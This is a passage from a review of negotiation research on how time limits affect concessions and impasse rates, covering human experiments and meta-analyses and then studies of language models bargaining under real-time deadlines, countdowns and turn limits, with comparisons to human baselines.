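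An inflexible opponent weakened the effects of time pressure, perhaps because negotiators saw little point in cooperating with someone who would not move. Incentives for good performance weakened the effect on cooperation. Negotiators who keep what they win lose money by conceding at the last minute, while those paid a fixed amount do not.

Economists normally pay participants according to their results, so this could help explain why their experiments show less of the softening that psychologists found. It is hard to reconcile with Druckman's suggestion that pay strengthened the effect of the 45-second limit. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, since one concerns cooperative strategies across many experiments and the other concessions in a single experiment, but they make it risky to attribute the later impasses to pay.

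The Turkish experiment conflicts with the earlier finding on impasse but not with the one on concessions, because the pairs that agreed within 90 seconds conceded much faster than those with ten minutes. Faster concessions don't guarantee a deal. If two people concede three times as fast because they have 90 seconds instead of ten minutes, they still concede less than half as much in total before time runs out.

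### Comparing the designs

The later economic experiments differ in much more than their time limits. The table lists impasse rates from the longest limit, or no limit, to the shortest.

| Experiment | Limits compared | Sum at stake | Games per person | Rival fairness claims | Private information | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish experiment | 10 minutes, 90 seconds | 60 or 108 lira | 1 | Strong, from the quiz and old salaries | No | 4.5%, 31.4% |
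| Reverse ultimatum game, one responder | None, 3 minutes, 1 minute | $1.25 a game | 25 | None built in | No | 12.7%, 20.2%, 22.0% |
| Reverse ultimatum game, two responders | None, 3 minutes | $1.25 a game | 25 | None built in | No | 0.7%, 0.4% |
| *Concession Bargaining* | 5 rounds, 3 rounds | 650 points a game | 4 | Some, from unequal outside options | No | 19.1%, 9.0% |
| Ten-second games in California | 10 seconds only | $1 to $6 a game | 120 | Some, over the larger amounts | Yes | 39% |

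A tight limit can cause impasse even without private information, since both Turkish players knew the size of the budget. The ten-second games were the only ones with private information, and there were no comparison games with a longer limit, so their high impasse rate is not evidence of how private information changes the effect of a deadline.

Inexperience can't be the only cause either, because people who played the reverse ultimatum game 25 times still failed to agree more often with a deadline than without one. But inexperience may have contributed to the Turkish result, since each pair in that study bargained only once.

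A shorter limit doesn't always cause more impasses. In the reverse ultimatum game, cutting the time from three minutes to one made little difference to how often pairs failed to agree. But only one player could make offers in that game, so a pair could settle with one offer and an acceptance. In the Turkish pairs, both players had demands to lower, so 90 seconds may be too short for their task even if it is ample for the reverse ultimatum game.

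The effect of competition is easier to isolate because Gneezy and colleagues varied it within the same game. In that game, a deadline raised the impasse rate only when there was one responder.

Rival claims to fairness are a plausible cause of the Turkish result, but the table can't isolate their effect because the experiment with the strongest rival claims was also the only one in which people bargained just once and could exchange offers and messages freely. *Concession Bargaining* suggests that such claims are not enough by themselves to produce that result. Without a deal, one player got 175 points and the other 25. An equal split of the 650 points gives each player 325, but equal gains over the no-deal payoffs require 400 for the first player and 250 for the second. Pairs with these rival claims still agreed more often under the shorter limit.

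The shorter limit may have helped there because it was set in rounds instead of seconds, or because the game ended as soon as neither player conceded. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the limits of three and five rounds but letting players continue after a round without concessions.

The type of time pressure may also matter. A time cost gives people a reason to settle but does not by itself end the negotiation, so meta-analyses that mix time costs with deadlines may find more agreement than deadlines alone would produce. The evidence for this is limited. In the experiments by Güth and colleagues, shrinking the sum over time led people to agree sooner but did not significantly reduce impasses.

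### Refusing to concede and running out of time

Some of the conflict between results disappears if impasses have two main causes that respond to time pressure in opposite ways. Negotiators may refuse to concede because they expect the other side to give way later, or they may be willing to settle but run out of time. A shorter limit leaves less time to hold out but makes running out of time more likely.

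A short time limit can reduce impasses on one task and increase them on another, even if on both tasks it makes fewer people hold out and more pairs run out of time. Suppose that 100 pairs bargain over a task on which people often hold out. With a long limit, 20 pairs fail because someone refuses to concede, and none run out of time. A short limit cuts the refusals to 5 but leaves another 10 pairs without enough time, so impasses fall from 20 to 15. On a second task, people seldom hold out, and only 4 pairs fail under the long limit, all because someone refuses to concede. If the short limit again cuts refusals by three quarters, to 1, and makes 10 pairs run out of time, impasses rise from 4 to 11.

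*Concession Bargaining* followed this pattern. Cutting the number of rounds from five to three reduced failures from refusing to concede by far more than it increased failures from running out of rounds. The reverse ultimatum game also fits the pattern in part. With a one-minute limit, proposers ended fewer games, but more games ran out of time.

In the Turkish experiment, only 4.5 percent of pairs given ten minutes failed to reach agreement. A shorter limit could therefore lower the impasse rate by at most 4.5 percentage points but could raise it by far more. If many of the experiments Stuhlmacher and colleagues pooled had high impasse rates under low time pressure, a shorter limit could have lowered them by more.

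This explanation doesn't fit every result, because time pressure can increase refusals as well as reduce them. In the ultimatum experiment by Sutter and colleagues, hurried responders refused more offers, even though they could not have been waiting for a better one. Mosterd and Rutte found that negotiators with constituents competed more when time was short. The explanation also needs a direct test, because it was fitted to results that were already known. Researchers could give pairs one task on which they often hold out and another on which they seldom do, set the same long and short time limits for both, and count the two kinds of failure separately.

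The instructions participants receive may also affect the result. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched more than 175 negotiation exercises and found 3,055 matches for words that indicate agreement and 232 for words that indicate impasse, even though they searched for more impasse words. The count is crude, because a search for "agree" also picks up phrases such as "no agreement". But researchers use many of these classroom exercises as experiments, and a participant who thinks the aim is to reach a deal may respond to a deadline by settling.

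Such instructions could explain some of the difference between negotiation exercises and economic experiments, which usually just state what each outcome pays. But they could not explain why the economic experiments disagree with each other. Researchers would have to vary both the instructions and the time limit to test this, since a push towards agreement might reduce impasses equally under short and long time limits.

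### What pooling can hide

An average can hide opposite effects. Carnevale and Lawler found that time pressure softened cooperative negotiators but hardened individualistic ones. Druckman's meta-analysis counts the same experiment, with its average correlation of 0.33, as evidence that time pressure increases yielding.

The pooled result then depends on the mix of negotiators in the studies. Suppose time pressure raises the agreement rate by 20 percentage points among people who bargain for themselves and lowers it by 20 points among people who represent others. The average effect is a rise of 10 points if three quarters of the pairs bargain for themselves and a fall of 10 points if three quarters represent others, even though the effect within each group is 20 points in both cases.

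Pooling can also hide disagreement between measures in the same experiment. In Hamner's experiment, time pressure hardly affected one measure of yielding (a correlation of 0.04) and strongly affected another (0.50), but their average, 0.27, looks like a moderate effect on both.

Impasses also complicate measures of speed, because a pair that never agrees has no agreement time. In a 1969 experiment with a limit of 12 rounds, Komorita and Barnes gave a score of 13 to pairs that failed to agree. Druckman suspects that this arbitrary score made the pairs under low time pressure seem faster than they were, and so understated the effect of time pressure.

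The time-pressure experiments that Druckman pooled date from 1969 to 1986, and most were small. Carnevale and Lawler's correlation of 0.33, with 40 degrees of freedom, is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.57. Effects on impasse are even harder to detect in small samples. If a short limit doubled the impasse rate from 10 to 20 percent, an experiment with 40 pairs under each limit would have about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Combining experiments reduces this problem if they measure the same thing.

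It does not help if the missing experiments differ from the published ones. Almost all of the experiments in Druckman's analysis came from refereed journals, where a clear effect may be easier to publish than a null result. Druckman also stopped looking for experiments on an influence once additional ones seemed unlikely to change whether its effect was statistically significant.

Druckman judged the risk by calculating how many missing experiments it would take to overturn each result. Suppose five published experiments each have a *z* score of 2, just past the usual threshold for significance. Their combined score is the sum of the scores divided by the square root of the number of experiments, which is 10/√5, or about 4.5. That is well above the 2.33 needed for significance at the 1 percent level in a one-sided test. It would take 14 missing experiments with an average score of 0 to bring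 it below that threshold, since 10/√19 is about 2.29.

The calculation is less reassuring if the missing results point in the opposite direction. Four missing experiments with scores of −1 would be enough, because they would lower the combined score to 6/√9, or 2. This matters most for impasse, where several later experiments found the opposite of the pooled result.

More recent reviews have not resolved the conflict. Abramson warns that time pressure can make negotiators more competitive, less flexible and less willing to share information. The review cites experiments and earlier reviews but no newer meta-analysis. Its warning reflects the studies in which time pressure made negotiators tougher, more than it reflects the average effect that Stuhlmacher and colleagues found.

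*How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024), a newer meta-analysis on a related question, pooled four decades of research on risky decisions. Time pressure made people more willing to take risks in 38.5 percent of the effects and less willing in 61.5 percent. Belli and colleagues propose that the direction depends partly on the type of time limit and on how severe and noticeable the possible losses are.

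Holding out near a deadline is also risky. With ten seconds left to answer Ben's offer of 45 dollars, Ann may accept if she is thinking about losing the 45 dollars, and refuse if she is thinking about the extra 5 she could still win.

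## Language models negotiating against the clock

A person with ten seconds left can look at a clock or feel that time is short. A language model reads and writes text in word pieces called tokens, and the text doesn't show how many seconds have passed unless someone adds the time to it. Counting tokens isn't a reliable way to measure time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that a model may need 4 seconds to write 200 tokens of code on one processor and 20 seconds on another.

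Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested how real-time deadlines affect bargaining by language models. They ran most of their experiments around the end of 2025 and added more in May 2026.

### A job offer in four to six minutes

Two copies of the same model negotiated a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. They had to settle seven issues, and each side had a private table of points. On salary and location, one side's gain was the other's loss. Other issues allowed trades. For example, the earliest starting date was worth 4,000 points to the manager and nothing to the candidate, while ten days of holiday were worth 4,000 to the candidate and nothing to the manager. Each side also had an outside option worth 4,500 points.

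The copies took turns. Each turn consisted of a message and, usually, a proposed contract. The other side could accept the contract, answer with a new proposal, or leave the negotiation and take its outside option. The time limit was 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Sehgal and colleagues deducted the time a model took to produce its reply, plus the time it would take to speak the message aloud at 150 words a minute, so a message of 100 words used another 40 seconds. The instructions explained this rule, but the models had no clock.

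In one condition, the instructions gave the time limit once, at the start. In the other, each incoming message also began with the time left, such as "137 seconds left". A model that could track time by itself would have gained little from this countdown.

### The same offers, accepted more often

The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that powered ChatGPT at the time. It reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations without the countdown and in 97 of 300 with it.

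| Time limit | Deals without countdown | Deals with countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| 300 seconds | 1 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| 360 seconds | 11 of 100 | 56 of 100 |

The model closed three times as many deals with 300 seconds and a countdown as it did with 360 seconds and no countdown.

The offers hardly changed. The last offer in a negotiation was worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together in both conditions, more than twice their combined outside options. Salary concessions would not change this total, because they only move points from one side to the other. But Sehgal and colleagues also compared offers that were equally good for the side receiving them, and the odds of acceptance were still 6.4 times as high with the countdown. An offer with a 1 percent chance of acceptance without the countdown would have about a 6 percent chance with it.

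If every deal were worth 19,500 points to the pair, and pairs that failed got their outside options, worth 9,000 in total, pairs would have averaged about 9,400 points without the countdown and 12,400 with it. Even with the countdown, two thirds of the negotiations failed. No human pairs took part, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better.

### The same model under a turn limit

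Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the time limit with a limit of 5 to 9 messages in total. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 98 to 100 percent of negotiations, depending on the limit. In the five negotiations that failed, one side deliberately took its outside option.

Under the tightest turn limit, the model settled all seven issues within five messages in 99 percent of negotiations. Under the time limits without a countdown, pairs exchanged 6.7 messages on average. At an average of about 45 seconds a message, five messages would have taken less than four minutes, so many pairs would have finished within even the shortest time limit if they had bargained as they did under the five-message limit.

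A model can track a turn limit by counting messages, but to track a time limit it has to convert words into seconds and allow for its own writing time. Longer messages also use up more time, but not more turns. Comparing the two kinds of limit rules out poor negotiating skill as the main cause of the failures, but it can't separate the effects of these differences.

Later models also reach agreement reliably under turn limits. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models bargain over a price against a simulated opponent for a limited number of rounds. When a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed in 98.2 percent of negotiations, GPT-5.5 in 99.2 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 99.7 percent. But agreement was easy in this task. The simulated opponent became more willing to accept as the last round approached, and a simple rule that gave up 30 percent of its remaining room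 with each offer agreed in 99.9 percent of cases. The language models differed more in how good their deals were.

### Faster speech and a harder negotiation

The 150-word rule might have produced the result by making talk use up an unusual amount of time. Sehgal and colleagues therefore shortened the limits and counted only the time the model took to produce its replies. With 30 seconds, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 1 percent of negotiations without the countdown and 84 percent with it. With 60 seconds, the figures were 83 and 96 percent. With 120 seconds or more, almost every negotiation ended in a deal, with or without the countdown.

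The countdown therefore helps when time is scarce, whether or not speech takes time. When there is plenty of time, the model reaches agreement without it, so a test with a generous limit would not reveal its difficulty with short ones.

In another negotiation, a start-up company and the animator it wanted to hire had eight issues to settle. GPT-5.1-chat-latest made no deals without the countdown. With it, the model closed 3 to 5 percent of negotiations at limits of 360 to 480 seconds and none at 240 or 300. Across the three longer limits, it made 12 deals in 300 negotiations with the countdown and none in 300 without it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But with rates so close to zero, we can't tell much from this result about how much a countdown helps in other negotiations.

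### A reminder to hurry

In a further condition, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a fixed sentence at the start of each incoming message: "Deadline approaching--act with urgency." It did not include the time left, yet it produced more deals than the countdown. The difference was statistically significant at the 360-second limit and for the three limits combined.

So the model could settle more often without knowing the exact time. With the countdown, it had to infer that having 60 seconds left was a reason to accept a decent offer, and the reminder made that inference unnecessary. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be acting on the time left, not only estimating it.

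However, the reminder doesn't make a model sensitive to time. It appeared from the first reply onwards, when the deadline was still minutes away, so a model could follow it by settling as early as possible. Settling early is useful when almost any deal is much better than none, but the reminder could lead to hasty agreements when good trades take longer to find.

### Repeating the limit and calculating the time

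The models may also have failed because the deadline, which the instructions mentioned only once, had little influence later in the conversation. In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested this by repeating the total limit with every message, without saying how much time was left. In a separate condition, they told the models to estimate the remaining time before each reply by counting the words so far, dividing by 2.5 to get the seconds used, and subtracting that from the limit.

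Each row below covers 300 negotiations per condition, with the three time limits combined. The percentages are the share that ended in a deal.

| Model and added instruction | Limit stated once | With the added instruction | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, limit repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, limit repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, limit repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
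| GPT-4.1, time calculation | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, time calculation | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, time calculation | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Repeating the limit helped little, so forgetting the deadline can't be the main problem. The calculation helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, but helped GPT-4.1 less than the countdown did. It made no clear difference to GPT-5-mini, whose drop of 2 percentage points could easily be chance.

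When Sehgal and colleagues stopped deducting time for speech, the calculation clearly hurt GPT-5-mini. With the calculation, the model closed 21 percent of deals at 240 seconds, 52 percent at 300 and 60 percent at 360, compared with 95 to 98 percent at the same limits without it. Because the rate with the calculation rose with the limit, many pairs were probably running out of time, perhaps because the model wrote more before each reply.

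The formula may also have suited some models better than others, because it counts only speaking time. In the original experiment without the countdown, GPT-5.1-chat-latest used about 627 words per negotiation. These took 251 seconds to speak, out of an average limit of 300, so the formula would have been nearly right. GPT-5-mini used 378 words, which took 151 seconds to speak. It spent most of the other 149 seconds producing its replies, and the formula leaves that time out. If GPT-5-mini had followed the instructions exactly, it could have calculated that it had two minutes left when its time had nearly run out.

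With the countdown, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 32 percent of negotiations in the original experiment but only 23 or 24 percent in May. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, because the name does not refer to a fixed version. Sehgal and colleagues therefore compare each new condition only with tests they ran at the same time.

### Ten versions of the test

Sehgal and colleagues repeated the main comparison with other models, some at several reasoning settings. Reasoning here means text that a model writes for itself before it replies. The speech rule does not count this text, but producing it takes real time. The last three columns are for the condition without the countdown.

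| Model | Deals without countdown | Deals with countdown | Messages per negotiation | Words per message | Reasoning tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 | 106 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 | 99 | 1,498 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 | 93 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 | 141 | 1,792 |
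| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 | 216 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% | 3.3 | 153 | 615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.2 | 142 | 785 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9 | 208 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.9 | 49 | 2,555 |

The countdown never lowered the overall deal rate, but the increase was statistically significant in only five of the ten comparisons after correction for multiple testing. GPT-4.1 did best, although it writes no reasoning. With the countdown, it closed 97 percent of deals at 360 seconds and 33 percent at 240 seconds. Qwen3-8B without reasoning closed nearly a third of its deals with or without the countdown, and Sehgal and colleagues could not explain why the countdown made no difference.

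In six of the rows, the deal rate is 1 percent or less without the countdown and below 4 percent with it. A model that almost never agrees may be bad at judging time, bad at negotiating or too slow to exchange enough offers, and the deal rate can't show which. Sehgal and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.5's main problem is negotiating skill, but the length of its messages may also explain the result. Without reasoning, it wrote 208 words at a time, which took 83 seconds to speak, so a pair had time for only about three messages. GPT-5.1 had the same problem. Testing these models with a limit of five messages, as was done with GPT-5.1-chat-latest, would show whether they can negotiate the deal at all.

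Long messages may themselves be a failure to adapt, since the instructions stated both the deadline and the speaking rate. The countdown shortened GPT-5.1-chat-latest's messages only slightly, from 93 words to 87.

### What long reasoning costs in seconds

GPT-5 used about 350 words per negotiation, which took 140 seconds to speak. With an average limit of 300 seconds, that left about 160 seconds to produce two or three messages, or roughly a minute each. By the same estimate, GPT-5.1-chat-latest took about 7 seconds a message and Qwen3-8B with reasoning took more than two minutes. Pairs of Qwen3-8B models often ran out of time after one offer and one reply. Turning off the model's reasoning raised the deal rate from zero to 31 percent under the same deadline.

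All the models in this experiment date from 2025, and much stronger ones are in use as of December 2026. Newer models still do much worse when the clock runs while they reason. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 50 tasks on websites and in games, such as winning a live auction before bidding closed. The best model completed 44 percent of the tasks with the clock running. Claude Opus 5, at a high reasoning setting, completed 70 percent when the clock stopped during its reasoning and 14 percent when the clock kept running.

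Slow computers explain only part of that drop. In another version, Tang and colleagues moved the clock forward by one second for every 64 tokens a model wrote, however fast the computer was. Claude Opus 5 still completed only 30 percent. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42 to 58 percent when the clock stopped, but lowered it from 16 to 8 percent when the clock ran.

A model's late answers may be its most valuable. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, with rejection as the default if no answer came in time. Under a limit of 2.1 seconds, late answers would have been worth about five times as much as those that arrived in time. Answers with more than 400 reasoning tokens were the most valuable, and all of them were late. If bargaining works the same way,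 a negotiating model may miss the deadline most often on the offers that most need careful thought. But these were single decisions without an opponent, made under a much shorter limit.

### Do models register elapsed time?

The countdown experiments don't show whether a model has any sense of elapsed time when the text doesn't state it. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that models have some, because they can treat text length as a measure of time. The researchers showed six openly available models two replies of very different lengths and asked which had taken longer to write. Without any other clue, the models were right in 67 to 92 percent of cases.

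When users said they were in a hurry, most models shortened their answers, by about 11 percent on easy questions and 6 percent on the hardest set. Accuracy hardly changed on the easier questions. In a game where writing 500 tokens used up 5 seconds of a bomb's countdown, some models wrote less as time ran out.

In each of these tests, a model could respond to a cue in the text, such as the length of a reply, a user's request or the number of seconds left, without tracking how long its own work was taking. This fits the negotiation results, where GPT-5.1-chat-latest reacted to a countdown and a reminder but hardly at all to a deadline mentioned once.

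Models do worse when asked directly about their own speed. Garikaparthi had models estimate how many seconds a task would take them and then timed the work. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6 times too long, and GPT-4o's was nearly 4 times too long. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. A negotiating model with the same bias would greatly overestimate how much time had passed, which should make it settle early. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did the opposite, so a wrong estimate alone can't explain its failures.

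Even accurate information about time often has little effect on what models do. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models look up information again once it may be out of date. If a user asks twice about a share price, for example, the old answer may still be good enough after two seconds but not after two hours. The paper compares the choices of 18 models with those of human judges, on a scale where guessing scores 50 percent. The best model scored just over 55 percent without timestamps, and none scored above 65 percent with them.

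In that study, a general reminder to be aware of elapsed time did almost nothing, although a reminder to hurry worked well in the negotiations. One likely reason is that telling a model to hurry specifies what to do, while telling it to be aware of time leaves it to work that out. Detailed rules with examples did not help most models much either, but extra training on similar conversations produced large gains in several small models.

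### Newer models with a clock

Some newer models keep close to a requested time when they have access to a clock. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three models to work on tasks for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 percent. When the requested time increased 16-fold, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long.

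A model with access to a clock may not check it in time. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first looked at the clock, and answered after fifteen. In a five-minute negotiation, it would have run out of time before making an offer.

The models also relied on time cues to estimate how long a finished task had taken. When Sol could see the time cues in the record, it was typically off by 7 percent. Without them, its estimates were typically off by a factor of more than 5, and those of Astra and Fable by a factor of about 2.6. Sehgal and colleagues gave their negotiators neither a clock nor timestamps, so even the newest of these models might struggle under the same conditions.

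Astra's results suggest that it might do much better with a clock. But working for a set time is easier than reaching a deal before a deadline, because a model can fill spare time by waiting, as Astra sometimes did after it appeared to have finished. A negotiator has to leave the other side enough time to read and accept an offer.

Training against a running clock may help more than better instructions. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) reports that models trained this way did at least as well as every alternative at all levels of time pressure. They still did worse as time got shorter, and the tasks did not include bargaining. A direct test would repeat the job negotiation with newer models, with and without a clock, and also run each model under a turn limit to check that it can reach the deal at all.

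## Human results as a reference for language models

Sehgal and colleagues list the lack of a human baseline as a limitation of their experiments, because without one they can't tell whether the countdown brings models up to the human level. Other studies have given people and models the same bargaining task, but none of those described below varied a time limit in seconds.

### One house, sold by people and by models

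In *Language of Bargaining*, Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people negotiate the price of a house. The seller could not accept less than $225,000 and the buyer could not pay more than $235,000. Each earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 between the price and their limit, but neither earned a bonus if they made no deal. Every pair had 15 minutes. In one round people could only type prices, and in another they talked over an audio call with a new partner.

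Pairs failed to agree in 10 percent of the 230 typed negotiations and about 3 percent of the 178 spoken ones. The typed negotiations took 9.5 minutes on average and the spoken ones 6.5, so the time limit probably put little pressure on most pairs.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared these human records with four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Each model bargained with a copy of itself in 100 negotiations. People had 15 minutes, but the study reports no time limit for the models.

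### Two measures of how offers move

To describe concessions, Shah and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each bargainer's offers, *y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*), where *x* is the round and *y* the offer. The tanh function rises from −1 to 1, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so the offers move between *d* − *b* and *d* + *b*. They move fastest in round *c*/*a*, and a larger *a* makes the change more sudden.

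Suppose Ben is the buyer and raises his offer from about $210,000 to about $230,000 over ten rounds, so in thousands of dollars *d* is 220 and *b* is 10. He could raise it suddenly (*a* = 1, *c* = 5) or gradually (*a* = 0.25, *c* = 1.25).

| Ben's offer in round | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | $210,000 | $210,400 | $220,000 | $229,600 | $230,000 |
| Gradual | $212,400 | $215,400 | $220,000 | $224,600 | $227,600 |

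The first measure, burstiness, is based on the top speed of concession, *a* × *b*, which is 10,000 dollars a round for sudden Ben and 2,500 for gradual Ben. Before multiplying, Shah and colleagues rescale *a* and *b* to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations in the study. If *a* ranged from 0 to 2 and *b* from 0 to 20, sudden Ben's burstiness would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and gradual Ben's 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.06. Because of this rescaling, burstiness scores from different studies are not comparable.

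The second measure is the concession-rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(*aT*), where *T* is the number of rounds. The offers move at at least two thirds of their top speed for 1.32/*a* rounds, and the index is the share of the negotiation outside that period. A high score means nearly all the movement came in one short burst. Sudden Ben scores 1 − 1.32/10 = 0.87 and gradual Ben scores 1 − 1.32/2.5 = 0.47.

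Neither formula contains *c*. Ben would get the same two scores whether his burst came in round 2 or round 9, so the measures can't show whether a bargainer saves concessions for the end. The ratio *c*/*a* would show this, but the tables that compare people with models leave it out. The curve also measures time in rounds, not seconds.

The results below are for negotiations in words. Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern when the two sides exchanged only numbers.

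| | Median price | Burstiness, buyer | Burstiness, seller | Rigidity, buyer | Rigidity, seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

As sellers, the models conceded much as people did, but as buyers they conceded more evenly than people. People typically split the gain equally, whereas two of the models typically settled at the lowest price the seller could accept.

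The rigidity scores need checking before anyone uses them as a human standard. *LLM Rationalis?* also describes rigidity as the share of turns in which a bargainer refuses to concede or repeats an offer. Gradual Ben raises his offer every round, so he scores 0 by that definition instead of 0.47. The number of rounds is uncertain too. Shah and colleagues give 5.1 rounds for the typed human negotiations, but Heddaya and colleagues counted an average of 29.2 turns and 17.9 new offers in the same negotiations. With *a* = 1, the index is 0.74 for 5.1 rounds and 0.93 for 17.9.

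### Time pressure as part of a story

Shah and colleagues also wrote time pressure into the models' instructions. One seller had plenty of interested buyers and was in no hurry, while another was desperate to sell during a recession. When the instructions included details of the house, the median price was the same for both sellers with three of the four models. With o4-mini, the desperate seller got more than the patient one (235,000 dollars versus 226,300).

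These results are weak evidence about deadlines. The stories changed how good the seller's alternatives were as well as how rushed the seller was. The negotiations were not timed, and no people played these versions. The example instructions for buyers also gave a target price of $225,000, while the human buyers' instructions gave $220,000. A model buyer that kept returning to $225,000 may have been following its instructions.

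### Similar totals from different trades

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian program. Groups of three traded coloured chips. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and 1 dollar. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Ann and 90 cents to Ben, and she swaps it for one of his green chips, she gains 30 cents and he gains 40.

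The rules limited the game to nine proposals, three from each player, but people also had to fit two games into a 30-minute session. The Bayesian program used accepted and refused trades to estimate what the chips were worth to the other players, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The table covers the three-colour version of the game.

| | Share of the largest possible joint gain | Proposer's average gain from an accepted trade | Chips given per chip received, accepted trades |
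|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian program | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o gained about the same in total, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. But people mostly swapped similar numbers of chips, while GPT-4o gave away many more than it asked for. That worked because its opponents were copies of itself. Qian and colleagues never had people trade with GPT-4o, and they warn that tougher opponents could exploit such generous trades.

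The joint gains of people and models rose fairly steadily over the nine turns, with no rush at the end. A player who waited in this game gave up one of only three chances to propose, so players had a reason to make offers from the start. The steady rise therefore doesn't show that either people or models would ignore a deadline.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026), which adds AI assistance to the same game, uses the results of 72 of these people as its no-AI baseline. Later studies can reuse a human baseline this way if they keep the task and rules the same.

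### Business students against GPT-5

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used exercises from business school negotiation courses, limited to six rounds of messages. In a job negotiation with several issues, 23 pairs of students achieved on average 87 percent of the largest possible joint gain. Pairs of GPT-5 models achieved 96 percent and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 models 80 percent.

Students also bargained directly with GPT-5. When they sold it a property, 82 of 89 negotiations ended in a deal, and GPT-5 got 60 percent of the gain. In another job negotiation, 51 of 55 ended in a deal, and the students got 54 percent, which could differ from an equal split by chance. These shares cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. Leaving out impasses has little effect on the comparison here, because an impasse gives both sides a gain of zero, so including them would lower both averages in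 the same proportion.

The results also show how much deal rates depend on the type of limit. GPT-5 reached a deal in 96 percent of its negotiations against other models in *PieArena*. The same version reached a deal in 1 percent of Sehgal and colleagues' timed job negotiations without a countdown. The tasks and opponents also differed, but the contrast is a reason not to treat either figure as a measure of the model's general ability to reach agreement.

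Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, describe the evidence on whether people and models bargain alike as mixed. For example, they cite a study of supply chain negotiations in which models behaved much like people but reached deals more often. They recommend treating model negotiations as informative about human ones but not interchangeable with them.

One method uses a small human sample to correct a large set of model results. Suppose model pairs fail to agree in 5 percent of 10,000 negotiations covering many situations. Researchers also test human pairs in 200 of those situations and find that they fail 30 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the models in the same 200. The corrected estimate for people is 5 + (30 − 6) = 29 percent. This estimate is more precise than one from the human sample alone only if the models tend to fail in the same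 situations as people. To study deadlines this way, researchers would still need to test some human pairs under the same time limit.

### Scoring models without a human standard

*TERMS-Bench*, the price negotiation test by Zhang and colleagues, uses no human participants, so it avoids the problem of matching people and models. Its concepts come from bargaining theory and negotiation research. The simulated opponent has a worst acceptable price, a level of urgency between 0 and 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The model being tested has to infer all three from the opponent's prices and messages.

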